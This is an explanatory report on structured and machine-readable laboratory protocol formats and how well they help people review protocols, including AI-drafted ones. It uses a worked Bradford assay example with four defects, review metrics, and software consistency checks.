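# Structured and machine-readable laboratory protocols as aids to human review

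## Laboratory protocols, their formats and the errors a reviewer looks for

A laboratory protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It lists the materials and gives the parameters, or values, that each step needs, such as a volume, temperature, duration or wavelength. Most protocols are free prose, with no enforced structure. Researchers have also developed structured formats, in which steps, materials and parameters sit in defined fields or follow a fixed syntax. Some of these are machine-readable, so software can parse and check them. Researchers usually built such formats for use with robots. Whether they also help people find mistakes in a protocol is a separate question, and it matters more now that AI systems write protocols.

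Several people usually read a protocol before anyone runs it. The author rereads it, a colleague or supervisor who knows the method looks it over, and the technician who will do the work reads it again at the bench. If a robot will do the work, an automation engineer translates the protocol into code and often finds problems in the process. Little of this review is formal, and much of it happens during the experiment. A technician who reads "incubate for 10" will guess minutes or ask, whereas a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes between containers, executes its code as written.

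Laboratories that use AI to write protocols still rely on human review. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic cell-culture system that drafts protocols from the literature; people had to approve every draft before it was used in the laboratory. According to a Chinese press report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google's AI agents run repeated rounds of molecular design on a pipetting robot, but researchers still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the machine.

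A colleague who writes a protocol has usually done the experiment or a similar one, but a language model has not, and it may fill a gap with a guess that looks like any other instruction. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) tested an AI agent for laboratory automation and found that the main source of errors was the agent assuming things it could have asked the scientist about. In one protocol, it assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. The results were valid in structure but imprecise in meaning, which makes such errors harder for a reader to spot.

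*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models handle protocols, using 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols. Answers earned credit for following a change through to the later steps it affects. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks were deliberately hard and no human experts took the same test, so the scores do not show that a scientist would do better. They do suggest that a reviewer would have found things to correct in the models' answers.

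A project can also produce too many designs for anyone to read line by line. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a system connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 different reactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes strict automatic validation before any experiment ran. Most laboratories are far from working this way. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, compared with 54% in regulatory submissions and reporting, according to R&D World.

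### The range of formats

The table shows the same step, adding 250 µL of dye to every well of a 96-well plate, written in five quite different forms.

| Format | What it is | The dye step |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary sentences | Add 250 µL of dye to every well. |
| Headed template | Short entries under fixed headings | Reagent: dye. Volume: 250 µL. Wells: A1–H12. |
| Pseudocode | Code-like function calls with named arguments, for reading and not for running | `add(reagent="dye", volume="250 µL", wells="all")` |
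| Machine-readable language | A formal language that software can parse and check, whether or not a robot can run it | `transfer 250 uL from dye_stock to plate[A1:H12]` |
| Robot script | Code that drives a particular machine | `pipette.distribute(250, trough["A1"], plate.wells())` |

The pseudocode and the line of formal language are made-up examples. The last line follows the Python library of the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot.

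Only some of the information becomes more explicit from top to bottom. The robot script omits the unit, because the library always uses microlitres, and it also omits the word "dye", so a reader has to know what is in position A1 of the trough. According to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), a protocol must express the biological logic, the history of each sample, the timing and the quality controls, while device code must tie the procedure to a deck layout, particular wells and a vendor's commands. Someone reviewing only the script would see the device details clearly but would have to reconstruct much of what the protocol expresses.

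Translating a protocol from one format to another can also reveal missing information. Qiu and colleagues' system expanded the sentence "Medium is changed every other day" into function calls that remove the old medium, deliver new medium from a named bottle, and return the same dish to the incubator. The original sentence does not give a volume, which is easy to miss when reading it, but the function calls showed the volume as an empty slot marked null.

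### A dye assay with four defects

The Bradford assay is a routine and harmless way to measure how much protein a solution contains. The dye Brilliant Blue G binds to the protein, which shifts the dye's peak absorption from 465 to 595 nanometres (nm). The more protein there is, the more light the mixture absorbs at 595 nm. To convert that reading into a concentration, the experimenter measures standards, which are solutions of known protein concentration, and draws a curve through their readings. The manufacturer's instructions, Sigma-Aldrich's *Bradford Reagent* (2021), include a plate version that uses 5 µL of sample and 250 µL of dye per well.

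Suppose a laboratory has 24 samples and 8 standards and wants to measure each in triplicate. That makes 32 × 3 = 96 wells, a full plate. An AI system, or a hurried colleague, supplies this protocol:

> Prepare 20 mL of dye reagent at room temperature. Make eight protein standards between 0.1 and 1.4 mg/mL in the same buffer as the samples. Pipette 5 µL of each of the 24 samples and 8 standards into a 96-well plate, in triplicate. Add 250 µL of dye to every well and shake for 30 seconds. Incubate for 10 at room temperature. Read the absorbance at 450 nm. Draw a standard curve and use it to find the protein concentration of each sample.

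It reads well enough. It also has four defects, each of a different class.

An *ambiguous or incomplete parameter* is a value that the protocol mentions but does not specify well enough to follow, such as "Incubate for 10", which has no unit. Sigma-Aldrich's instructions allow 5 to 45 minutes and list the coloured complex as stable for up to an hour, so ten minutes is fine, ten seconds is too short and ten hours is far too long. Vague wording belongs in the same class. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists what the instruction "add the reagent and heat gently" leaves open, including which reagent, how much, in what units and within what safety limits. The survey argues that fluency with language cannot fill these gaps, because each one requires a decision by somebody who knows the experiment.

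The dye volume is a *cross-step inconsistency*, a conflict between parts of the protocol that are each acceptable alone. Ninety-six wells at 250 µL each need 24 mL, but the protocol specifies only 20 mL, so the last 16 wells would get nothing. In practice one would prepare more than 24 mL, because some liquid always stays in the trough and the tips. Twenty millilitres is exactly enough for 80 wells, so the mistake could easily have come from enlarging an earlier, smaller version of the experiment without updating the dye volume.

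Reading at 450 nm is a *scientific error*, meaning a well-formed, physically possible instruction that is wrong for the experiment's purpose. An ordinary plate reader can measure at 450 nm, and many other plate assays use that wavelength, so the number looks familiar. But 450 nm is close to the peak of the dye that has not bound protein, so the signal there would tend to fall as protein increases. *BioProAgent* (2026), a system that plans protocols for automated laboratories, checks for scientific and physical errors separately. It searches for the most probable protocol that passes a yes-or-no test for each, and a protocol that fails either test scores zero.

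Finally, the plate has no blank, a well with buffer and dye but no protein. This is an *omission*, a needed step, control or detail that the protocol leaves out. The dye absorbs some light at 595 nm even without protein, and users following the manual from Thermo Fisher, another supplier, subtract the average blank from every other reading. In Sigma-Aldrich's example data, from the test-tube version of the assay, the blank reads 0.433 and the standard at 0.25 mg/mL reads 0.742, so more than half of the standard's raw reading is background. An analyst could still fit a curve to uncorrected readings, because the background is present in both samples and standards, but the curve would have no point at zero and a contaminated batch of dye could go unnoticed. The plate has no room for three more wells, so the simplest repair is to replace one of the eight standards with plain buffer.

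These defects differ a good deal in what a reviewer needs to notice them. The missing unit is visible in a single line. To find the dye shortage, the reviewer has to connect two lines some distance apart and do a multiplication. To catch the wavelength error, the reviewer has to know the chemistry or look it up. The missing blank is perhaps the hardest to notice, because nothing written on the page is wrong and the reviewer must already have an idea of what should be there.

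The boundaries between these categories are not always sharp. A missing unit could be considered an omission, but it counts here as an incomplete parameter because the step and its number are both present. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, also sort errors into four very similar groups. All four concern the text of the protocol. An air bubble in a pipette or a tip that falls off can ruin the same plate, but a reviewer could not have predicted either from reading the protocol.

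### What it would mean to aid review

A format could help reviewers find a larger share of a protocol's defects (the detection rate), spend less time on each defect they find, raise fewer false alarms about things that are not defects, or agree more closely about what is wrong. It could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Take a reviewer who spends six minutes on the dye protocol, finds three of the four defects and raises one false alarm. The detection rate is 75%, the time is two minutes per defect, and three warnings in four are right. A more anxious reviewer raises twelve warnings, among them all four defects. That detection rate is 100%, but only a third of the warnings are right and somebody has to work through the other eight. Studies of automated checkers often combine the two quantities in a score called F1. With R for the detection rate and P for the share of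 warnings that are right,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which gives 0.75 for the first reviewer and 0.5 for the second. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on the costs. For a cheap dye assay it probably is. If the samples are irreplaceable, eight needless questions are a small price for the fourth defect.

Time per defect means little without the detection rate. For example, a reviewer who spots a missing unit in twenty seconds and then stops has an excellent time per defect, even if the protocol contains three other defects.

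Agreement has a similar trap. Imagine a protocol of 20 lines in which two reviewers each flag two lines, with no line in common. They agree about 16 of the 20 lines, or 80%, and yet they have not agreed on a single defect. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Here pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ comes out at about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Even high agreement is no proof of quality, of course, since two reviewers can miss the same thing.

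Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects there are, so researchers usually plant them. For *LABBench2* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems in biology, experts introduced an error into each protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause the experiment to fail unambiguously. This gives a clear answer key but favours errors with dramatic consequences, so the missing blank might not have qualified.

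A more serious difficulty is that the original protocol may already have contained defects. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested an automated checker on scripts for the OT-2 robot. Of eleven supposedly correct scripts from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library, two wrongly reused a pipette tip where it could carry material across. A checker that caught those errors would have been marked as raising false alarms under the original labels, so Setty and colleagues reported scores with both the original and corrected labels. The dye protocol has a similar gap. It does not give the order for dispensing the standards, and a rule in *AEGIS* requires Bradford standards to be dispensed from low to high concentration to limit carryover. A reviewer who raises this gets no credit under an answer key that lists only the four planted defects, but a careful technician might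 well find the comment useful.

People who build and use these formats disagree about how reviewers should be helped. One view is that explicit steps and parameters help the reader directly. In line with this, *Culsma* introduces a formal language for protocols that is meant to let a bench scientist read and verify the same text that software runs. Another view, which fits the approach of *Towards autonomous biology*, is that software should check protocols first, with tools such as type systems and simulation, and leave people to judge whatever it cannot. A third is that people should review protocols in plain language, whatever format the machine needs, because scientists already discuss and criticise experiments that way.

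## The case that explicit steps and parameters help the reader

The designers of formal protocol languages usually have robots in mind, but they often claim that structure also makes protocols easier for people to read. A scientist should be able to see what is missing, what happens in what order and where each sample goes, without running any software. The claim is older than AI-written protocols and comes largely from frustration with trying to repeat published experiments. In *Biocoder* (2010), Ananthanarayanan and Thies looked up a common test of whether a protein binds to DNA and found only that the method was "as described previously". The paper cited for it used the same phrase, and so did the next ones, so they had to follow four references, going back almost 15 years, to reach an actual protocol.

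### Two yeast protocols and the EXACT vocabulary

Soldatova, Aubrey and colleagues (2008), in *The EXACT description of biomedical protocols*, built their case on two examples from yeast genetics. One comes from a standard textbook and covers the first steps in preparing yeast cells to take up DNA. The instructions are to inoculate some liquid medium and incubate it "with shaking overnight" at 30 °C. They don't specify whether the yeast comes from a single colony on a plate or from another liquid culture, whether to shake at 20 revolutions per minute or 400, or whether overnight means 12 hours or 24. The next step is to count the culture, but the instructions give no method. The book is for yeast biologists, and an experienced one would know what to do, but a newcomer would have to guess.

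In the other example, Soldatova and colleagues followed a 2006 paper from another laboratory that described how to delete a yeast gene by fusing two fragments of DNA. The paper gave plenty of detail on strains, media and reaction conditions, but the group could not make the fused fragment. They contacted the author, who told them that both fragments need gel purification first, which means separating them on a gel and cutting out the right bands. The published protocol did not mention this step.

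Their answer was EXACT, an ontology of experiment actions. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. EXACT defines actions such as *move*, *add* and *incubate*, each with properties for the author to fill in. The line about growing the yeast overnight becomes nine actions. Three of them bring the medium, an empty flask and the plate of colonies to a clean hood, and later ones add 50 ml of medium and a single colony to the flask. The last is to shake the flask at 200 revolutions per minute and 30 °C for 12–24 hours.

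That answers the questions about the colony and the shaking. It also replaces "overnight" with a range, which shows the reader that the exact time does not matter much. Another field states the goal of growing the yeast until the medium turns cloudy, so the person at the bench can tell whether the step has worked.

EXACT would probably have helped less with the missing gel purification. An empty field is easy to see, but an omitted step doesn't leave one. EXACT does let an author list pre-conditions, which must be met before a procedure starts, and "purified fragments" could go there. But an author who forgot the step, or thought it too obvious to mention, would quite likely leave out the pre-condition too. The missing blank in the dye assay is the same kind of omission.

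### Required fields

A required field helps a reader most when a step is present but missing a detail. Deciding which details to require is difficult. If every action required a temperature, readers would soon learn to ignore the temperature field.

Soldatova, Nadis and colleagues examined hundreds of protocols and asked specialists which details each action needs (*EXACT2*, 2014). For an incubation, the material, conditions, temperature and period are essential, while the equipment and goal are optional. Temperature is essential for storage, because some materials must be kept at −80 °C and others at room temperature. It is optional for filtering, which people normally do at room temperature or at the temperature of the previous step. A reader who knows these rules can tell whether a missing detail is a real gap or did not need stating.

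One of their examples is an instruction to dissolve two growth factors in "0.1% BSA solution". BSA is a common protein from cow's blood. The percentage makes the instruction look precise, but it does not specify the liquid in which the BSA is dissolved, which could be water or a salt buffer, or that the work has to be sterile. A form with separate fields for the liquid and for sterility would make both omissions visible as blanks.

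*EXACT2* also describes how software could fill in such a form from prose. Given "Incubate at 30°C overnight", the program would enter the temperature and the period, then ask the user for the material and the conditions, which are missing. A person with a printed form could do the same. However, the program would enter the period as 16 hours, because that is the laboratory's default setting for "overnight". The paper notes that overnight means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others, and that bacteria can double in less than an hour. Someone reading "16 hours" on the finished form would have no reason to suspect that the original was vague.

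A required field exposes a gap only if nobody fills it with a guess. People can also fill in a field without adding much information. The EXACT version of the yeast protocol, for example, gives the colony's volume as "small volume". That is reasonable here, since nobody measures the yeast on an inoculating loop, but an author could write the same words where the volume mattered.

In the dye protocol, a duration field with a place for the unit would immediately show that "Incubate for 10" lacks one, but the wavelength field would contain 450 nm and look complete. A template could also include a line for the blank, which would be a real help, but someone would have to design it with plate assays in mind.

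### One action per step and fixed verbs

BioCoder is a C++ library that Ananthanarayanan and Thies released through Microsoft Research. To write a protocol, the user first declares the fluids and containers, then calls functions such as `centrifuge`, `combine_and_mix` and `store_until`. Other functions set a minimum or maximum time between steps. When the program runs, it prints the protocol as English instructions and draws a diagram of how the steps depend on one another, with warmer colours for longer steps.

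With BioCoder's functions, an author has to write out actions that prose can compress into a single verb. A protocol for extracting plant DNA told the reader to "wash with chilled 70% ethanol". A student took this to mean filling the tube with ethanol and draining it straight away. The method requires shaking the DNA pellet back into suspension on a vortex mixer, spinning the tube in a centrifuge, and then draining it. BioCoder gives the mixing and the spinning as separate instructions, so the reader doesn't have to infer them from the word "wash".

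Fixed verbs deal with the opposite problem, in which many words mean roughly the same thing. Biologists have many words for mixing, which BioCoder puts on a scale of four intensities: tapping, stirring, inverting, and a top level that covers vortexing, resuspending and dissolving. A reader who learns the scale does not have to wonder whether "mix gently" means tapping the tube or turning it over. The vocabulary needed is not large. Soldatova and colleagues found fewer than 100 distinct actions in the hundreds of protocols they read for EXACT2.

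How finely to divide a step is a matter of judgment, and it greatly affects a protocol's length. Ananthanarayanan and Thies used BioCoder to encode the first half of a yeast protocol that already existed in EXACT. Their version took 46 lines and the EXACT version took 704. Much of the difference is because the EXACT version describes how to prepare the plates and the growth medium, while the BioCoder version has one instruction, "inoculate". A reviewer who needs those details will find them in the longer version, but may tire before reaching them. Soldatova and colleagues expected that biologists would usually prefer a summary, with the option of expanding any step they were unsure about.

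Even in the shorter language, about 62% of the instructions in the BioCoder collection declare materials or mark the start of a new step rather than describe laboratory work. Some information that readers value also fits the format poorly. A warning such as "do not vortex!" is not an action, so BioCoder keeps it as a free-text comment, which a machine can ignore even though a person should follow it.

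### Errors found by encoding and errors found by reading

Ananthanarayanan and Thies encoded 66 protocols from textbooks, papers, commercial kits and working laboratories, and found several mistakes in them. In one protocol that a partner laboratory was using, step 6 was to "repeat the extraction", which could mean going back to step 3 or step 4. When they informally asked dozens of biologists, the usual answer was step 4, but the protocol's author had meant step 3. Two other protocols, both used by an undergraduate class, had a small centrifuge tube labelled as a cuvette and a 1.5 mL tube labelled as 1.5 µL, a thousand times too small. Apparently nobody had reported either mistake.

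This is good evidence that formal languages help expose errors, but it mostly concerns writing protocols rather than reviewing them. The problem with the tube labels was found when someone translated the prose into code and had to decide what every line meant. A reviewer normally receives the finished program, after someone else has made those decisions. A format could therefore be excellent for finding errors while encoding a protocol but no better than prose for finding them while reading one.

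The repeated extraction shows that explicit steps can still be wrong. If the translators had followed most of the biologists they asked, they would have written out the steps again from step 4, because BioCoder has no instruction for "repeat the extraction". The program would have been easy to follow but incorrect. A reader of the original prose might have asked where to repeat from, but a reader of the program would have had no reason to ask.

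Careful people missed an error when reading BioCoder programs. Several of the programs describe a miniprep, a small-scale extraction of DNA from bacteria, with an optional step that moves the liquid to a new tube. Instructions after that step should refer to the new tube, but in the reference programs they referred to the old one, which was by then empty. Two biology students who wrote their own versions made the same mistake. Every container had a name, so anyone could have traced the liquid from line to line, but only an automatic check of volumes revealed the problem.

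One of the students also typed 20 µL instead of 50 µL, and 2 minutes instead of 5. Both errors are valid quantities with valid units. A reader could catch them by checking the source or by knowing the method, but the code is no more helpful than a sentence for either.

The researchers tested BioCoder in the laboratory with the longest protocol in their collection, which has 225 instructions and takes about a week, from extracting plant DNA to cloning a gene in bacteria. A second-year undergraduate who had never worked with plant DNA carried it out using only the English text that BioCoder had generated. Her professor judged the result comparable to those of earlier interns, who had used the original protocol. Her laboratory mentor reported that she showed no confusion about the instructions, although she did ask how to operate equipment and why certain reagents were used.

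The run shows that a novice could follow the output and that nothing essential was missing. But she was not looking for errors, and she read generated English, not the code. Most suggestively, she managed a week's work from the BioCoder text, although she was the student who misread the ethanol wash, an action hidden in the prose protocol. This is a single anecdote, but it is the sort of result one would expect if explicit steps help.

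Seven outside experts, most of whom had written the original protocols, each compared a BioCoder text with its source. All seven considered the text complete and faithful, and one said that it "reads crisper and easier". They were checking translations of protocols that already worked.

When a language model writes a protocol straight into a structured format, the model interprets each line and may guess at its meaning. The reviewer then gets a full set of fields without the benefit of having filled them in. Reviewers could instead encode the model's prose themselves, but the two students, after two and a half hours of training and practice, needed between 70 minutes and two hours for each protocol. Few laboratories would spend that long reviewing a routine assay. It would take less time to have the model leave a field visibly empty whenever it lacks the value, provided that it can detect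 when it does.

### Autoprotocol, field by field

Autoprotocol is a format for life-science experiments that uses JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and their values. Scientists usually write a short Python script that generates the JSON. A file has two main parts, `refs` and `instructions`.

The `refs` part lists the containers. Each has a name, such as `reaction_plate`, and is either a new container of a stated type or an existing one with an identification number. The author must also give a storage condition for each container after the run or mark it for disposal, and the Python library rejects a container that has neither. This requirement is useful because prose protocols often end without saying what to do with the plate.

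The `instructions` part is a list of operations. The field `op` identifies the operation, for example `pipette`, `incubate` or `absorbance`, and the remaining fields depend on which operation it is. Quantities consist of a number, a colon and a unit, as in `"600:nanometer"`. Here is an incubation step from Autoprotocol's documentation:

```json
{
  "duration": "1:hour",
  "where": "ambient",
  "object": "sample_plate",
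  "shaking": false,
  "op": "incubate"
}
```

The plate called `sample_plate` stays at room temperature for an hour without shaking. The line of Python that generated this step did not set a value for shaking, so the library used its default, `false`. The JSON shows that default to a reader who might otherwise never have thought about it.

The incubation in the dye protocol would look much the same. The table compares the defective sentence with two possible translations. The pseudocode resembles the kind that the BioPlanner project used to test language models on protocols.

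| | Free prose | Pseudocode | Autoprotocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole step | Incubate for 10 at room temperature. | `incubate(item="assay plate", temperature="room", duration="10")` | `{"duration": "10:minute", "where": "ambient", "object": "assay_plate", "shaking": false, "op": "incubate"}` |
| What is incubated | Not stated | The assay plate | The assay plate |
| For how long | 10, no unit | 10, no unit | 10 minutes |
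| At what temperature | Room temperature | Room temperature | Room temperature |
| With shaking? | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The pseudocode can still omit the unit, since nobody will run it and nothing forces the writer to add one. The omission is easier to see there than in the sentence, because the 10 stands alone after "duration". The Autoprotocol version has no defect only because whoever translated it chose minutes, which happens to be right for this assay. Hours would have looked just as plausible. Similarly, in the later step that reads the plate, `"wavelength": "450:nanometer"` looks as plausible as 595 would.

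Autoprotocol helps a patient reader most by naming containers. Every transfer has a `from` field and a `to` field, so a reader can follow a sample through the file. In the introductory example in Autoprotocol's documentation, the Python script moves bacteria from four wells into four wells of another plate, but in the JSON printed below it, all four transfers come from the same well, `bacteria/0`. If the four source wells held different bacteria, this mismatch would ruin the experiment. Anyone who reads down the `from` fields can see it within seconds, though presumably many people have read the introduction without noticing it.

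Some features of the example would also slow a reviewer down. The pipetting steps number the wells from 0 to 3, while the step that reads the plate calls the same wells A1 to A4. The script states that the tube of medium holds 1,000 µL, but the JSON omits this figure. A reviewer with only the JSON could add up the four portions of 190 µL but could not check that the tube held enough. A reviewer could miss the dye shortage for the same reason, since Autoprotocol would list 96 wells with 250 µL beside each one but might not include the 20 mL in the trough.

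Not every default appears in the file either. An example in Autoprotocol's newer documentation, which seals and spins a plate, leaves some settings to the equipment vendor. Some of the names are also unclear. The four storage conditions include `warm_37`, `cold_4` and `cold_20`, and the last presumably means a freezer at −20 °C, though it has no minus sign. Bartley, Beal and colleagues, who drew on Autoprotocol for their language, LabOP, thought no existing format was both precise enough for automation and "human friendly".

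### Comparing two versions

Reviewers often see modified versions of protocols they have already approved. If the old and new versions are in the same structured format, ordinary software can list the lines that differ. Soldatova and colleagues wanted a tool that would compare published protocols and show where they differ, and Ananthanarayanan and Thies suggested that students could compare their protocols with their classmates' in this way.

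Suppose that the dye protocol did grow out of a version for 80 wells. A comparison of the two, in a made-up format, might look like this, with a minus sign for the old line and a plus sign for the new one:

```
  dye_prepared:  20 mL
  dye_per_well:  250 µL
- wells:         80
+ wells:         96
```

The reviewer sees a single change and would naturally ask what else should have changed with it. The software does not highlight the error, because that line did not change, but with three numbers so close together, most people would check the multiplication. This works less well with prose, especially when a language model has made the revision, because the model may reword every sentence while changing a single value. The comparison then marks the entire protocol as new.

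Line-by-line comparison depends on people writing the same thing in the same way, and a formal language does not guarantee that. One of BioCoder's two students wrote "vortex" where the reference program had "resuspend", and the students' versions of a second protocol had `store_for` in place of `incubate`. The researchers counted these as equivalent for a machine, but a line-by-line comparison would flag both. Two files that list instructions in a different order may also describe the same experiment, because Autoprotocol's documentation says that instructions need not run in the order listed, as long as each one waits for the steps it depends on.

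### What Culsma claims about bench scientists

*Culsma* (2026), by Chen, Sun and colleagues, is the most direct recent statement of this view. They argue that natural language cannot serve both people and machines, whereas a bench scientist can read and verify a Culsma program that an automated system then runs unchanged. If they are right, no error could be introduced between the version a person approved and the version the machine executed.

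Culsma's *Minimal Protocol* gives an idea of what the scientist would be reading. It declares a tube called `source`, which has a capacity of 100 µL and contains 10 µL of water, and an empty tube called `target`. Then it moves half of the water:

```
target << [source:5uL];
```

The tube capacities and starting volume are written out, so a reader can check that the source tube has enough liquid and that the target tube will not overflow. This is more than a reader can check in Autoprotocol's introductory example. An incubation is also fairly easy to recognize. In Culsma's *Core Concepts*, a block headed `with env(thermal = 37C, duration = 10min)` sets the temperature and time for the steps inside it.

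Other parts need some training. According to Culsma's *Material Mutation and Transfer*, a quantity in a transfer must have a unit, so `[source:1]` does not count as a measured transfer. But `[source]`, with no quantity, is valid and means that everything in the tube moves. A careful reader would query a missing volume in a prose protocol or a form. In Culsma, a scientist who had not learned this rule might think the author forgot the volume, and one who had learned it could not tell whether the author forgot it or meant to move everything.

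The published results concern what the language can express and run. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe a working implementation from start to finish, and the notes to the *Culsma* software report that version 1.0.9 covers all 173 steps in a set of benchmark protocols. This coverage matters because a language that left out a tenth of the steps would be of little use to a reviewer. But neither the paper's abstract nor the software notes mention a test of whether bench scientists could find mistakes by reading Culsma programs.

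## The case that software should check first and people should judge the rest

A formal protocol language could be worth having even if no bench scientist ever reads it. Software can add up every volume, keep track of every container, compare every setting with an instrument's limits, and repeat these checks after each revision. People do this kind of work badly. In the BioCoder miniprep, for example, only an automatic check revealed that the programs drew liquid from an empty tube. On this view, a protocol should reach a reviewer only after it has passed every check software can make, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the experiment makes scientific sense.

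*Towards autonomous biology* compares biology unfavourably with other branches of engineering, which replaced natural language decades ago with specifications that a compiler can verify. A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The comparison works well for units and volumes, which follow the same arithmetic in any field. It works less well for the biology, because there are no equations that predict whether a typical assay will give a useful answer, as there are for how a circuit will behave.

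### Eight kinds of check

Consistency checks differ mainly in how much someone has to describe in advance, from just a list of fields for the shallowest checks to a working model of the laboratory for the deepest.

The simplest check looks for missing or unusable entries. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns English requests into commands for a group of laboratory robots. Its control software confirms that each command has all its required fields, that the laboratory has the specified robot, and that the robot can perform the action with those settings. A check that only looked for an entry in the duration field would accept "Incubate for 10", even though the unit is missing.

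A units check would reject a duration of "10" because it has no unit of time, but it would accept "ten seconds" whether or not that was the right duration. More thorough checks also track units through calculations. For example, 5 µL of the strongest protein standard, at 1.4 mg/mL, contains 7 µg of protein, because concentration multiplied by volume gives mass. The check would fail if the protocol then used that result as a volume.

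Range checks compare a value with a minimum and a maximum. These limits often come from an instrument. *BioProAgent* includes a registry of limits for 22 instruments, and in one example it stops a centrifuge step at 25,000 g (25,000 times the force of gravity) because the rotor's limit is 15,000 g. Limits can also come from the method. Software could use the manufacturer's range of incubation times to reject ten seconds as too short, but somebody would have to enter that range for this assay.

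A material balance tests whether a protocol takes more out of a container than went in. After every step, the container must satisfy

V₀ + A − W ≥ R,

where V₀ is the volume at the start, A is everything added so far, W is everything withdrawn so far and R is the residue that the pipette cannot reach. Even with R at zero, the dye trough fails, because 20 − 96 × 0.25 = −4 mL. Going step by step also shows where the dye runs out. A pipette with eight tips fills one column of the plate at a time and uses 2 mL, so the trough is empty after ten columns and the eleventh gets nothing. Checking only the totals would be weaker, because a protocol that refilled the trough after the last column would pass.

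The same calculation applies to the samples. Each one needs 15 µL for its three wells, so a tube holding 12 µL would fail. But the calculation needs every starting volume. If the 20 mL of dye appears only in a comment, or isn't linked to the trough, the software cannot calculate the balance.

Besides tracking volume, software can record whether a plate has a lid or a seal, what each well contains and how much more it can hold. In the dye assay, each well ends up with 255 µL, which fits in a 300 µL well but would overflow a 200 µL one.

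A chemical compatibility check looks up each pair of materials in a table of dangerous combinations. It would not flag an ingredient that spoils an assay without being dangerous, such as the many detergents that interfere with the Bradford dye.

Other checks concern the order of steps. *BioProAgent* gives the example of a program that seals a plate before adding liquid to it, which the system corrects by swapping the two steps. These checks also include timing rules, such as reading the dye plate within an hour.

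Simulation combines many of these checks and can also account for the shapes and positions of the equipment. The software runs the whole protocol on a model of the robot, which may reveal that an arm cannot reach a plate or would hit a closed lid. According to The Robot Report, users of Opentrons' simulator can step through protocols of 10,000 or more actions and see each movement of liquid and labware before using any reagents.

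### The dye protocol after the checks

Applying the eight checks to the dye protocol gives the results below, assuming 300 µL wells, an ordinary buffer and a plate reader that covers the visible spectrum.

| Check | Result for the dye protocol |
|---|---|
| Required fields | Passes, if any entry counts as a duration |
| Units and dimensions | Fails: "10" has no unit |
| Ranges | Passes: the reader can measure at 450 nm |
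| Material balance | Fails: 4 mL too little dye |
| Container state and capacity | Passes: 255 µL fits in each well |
| Chemical compatibility | Passes: no dangerous mixture |
| Order of steps | Passes |
| Simulation | Passes once there is enough dye |

The checks catch the missing unit and the dye shortage, which a person could find without knowing anything about the assay. They don't catch the wrong wavelength or the missing blank. Even a perfect simulation of the robot would end with 96 readings at 450 nm, because the machines are physically able to take them.

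Somebody could write rules for both. One rule might require a reading at 595 nm whenever the reagent is Bradford dye. That would catch this error, but unless the rule's author had allowed for it, the rule would also raise a false alarm on an established variant of the assay that uses the ratio of plate readings at 590 and 450 nm. Another rule might require a blank on every plate with a standard curve. It would cover many more experiments, but it would raise false alarms whenever a laboratory had a good reason to measure the blank elsewhere. Rules this specific do exist, such as the *AEGIS* rule on the order for dispensing Bradford standards.

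This approach is difficult because there are so many assays. Laboratories can share a rule for a routine method, and it will soon save more work than it took to write. A new method has no rules yet, and reviewers probably need the most help with new methods. In The Robot Report's interview, Atwood of Opentrons attributes the drug industry's slow progress on verification partly to tacit knowledge that experienced laboratory workers have not written down as data.

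Supporters of software checks can accept all this. They claim only that reviewers who don't have to hunt for units and add up volumes will have more attention left for the wavelength and the blank. That is plausible if reviewers do use the time that way.

### BioScript's guarantees

A type system sorts the values in a program into kinds and rejects any operation given the wrong kind, such as one that needs a volume but is given a mass. Its designers can sometimes prove that certain errors will never occur in a program that passes its checks. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) did this for laboratories-on-a-chip, small devices that move droplets across a grid of electrodes.

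BioScript treats a fluid as used up once it goes into a mixture. In this made-up example, which follows the paper's notation, the compiler would reject the second line because the first has already used the sample:

```
a := mix sample with dye for 30s
b := mix sample with buffer for 30s
```

BioScript's type system suits droplets, which merge completely when they meet. It suits a trough of dye less well, because the trough supplies 96 wells in turn and the amount left matters. The system does not check volumes, so it would miss a dye shortage. Ott and colleagues suggest extending it to cover volume, temperature, pH and concentration.

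The rule against dangerous mixtures relies on a classification by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It sorts 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups and rates combinations of groups as incompatible, requiring caution, or compatible. A material can belong to several groups, and those in the test programs belonged to about three on average. For two materials with three groups each, the compiler checks nine pairs of groups and rejects the step if any pair is incompatible.

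The resulting mixture belongs to the groups of both ingredients and of any product, because traces of the ingredients usually remain. This makes the check cautious. An acid that a base has completely neutralised still counts as an acid, so a later step may trigger a false warning.

Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes the check will never try to use a fluid that is already gone or mix materials that the table marks as incompatible. Neither testing nor human review could guarantee this. The proof assumes that the table is right and that each bottle contains what the program declares.

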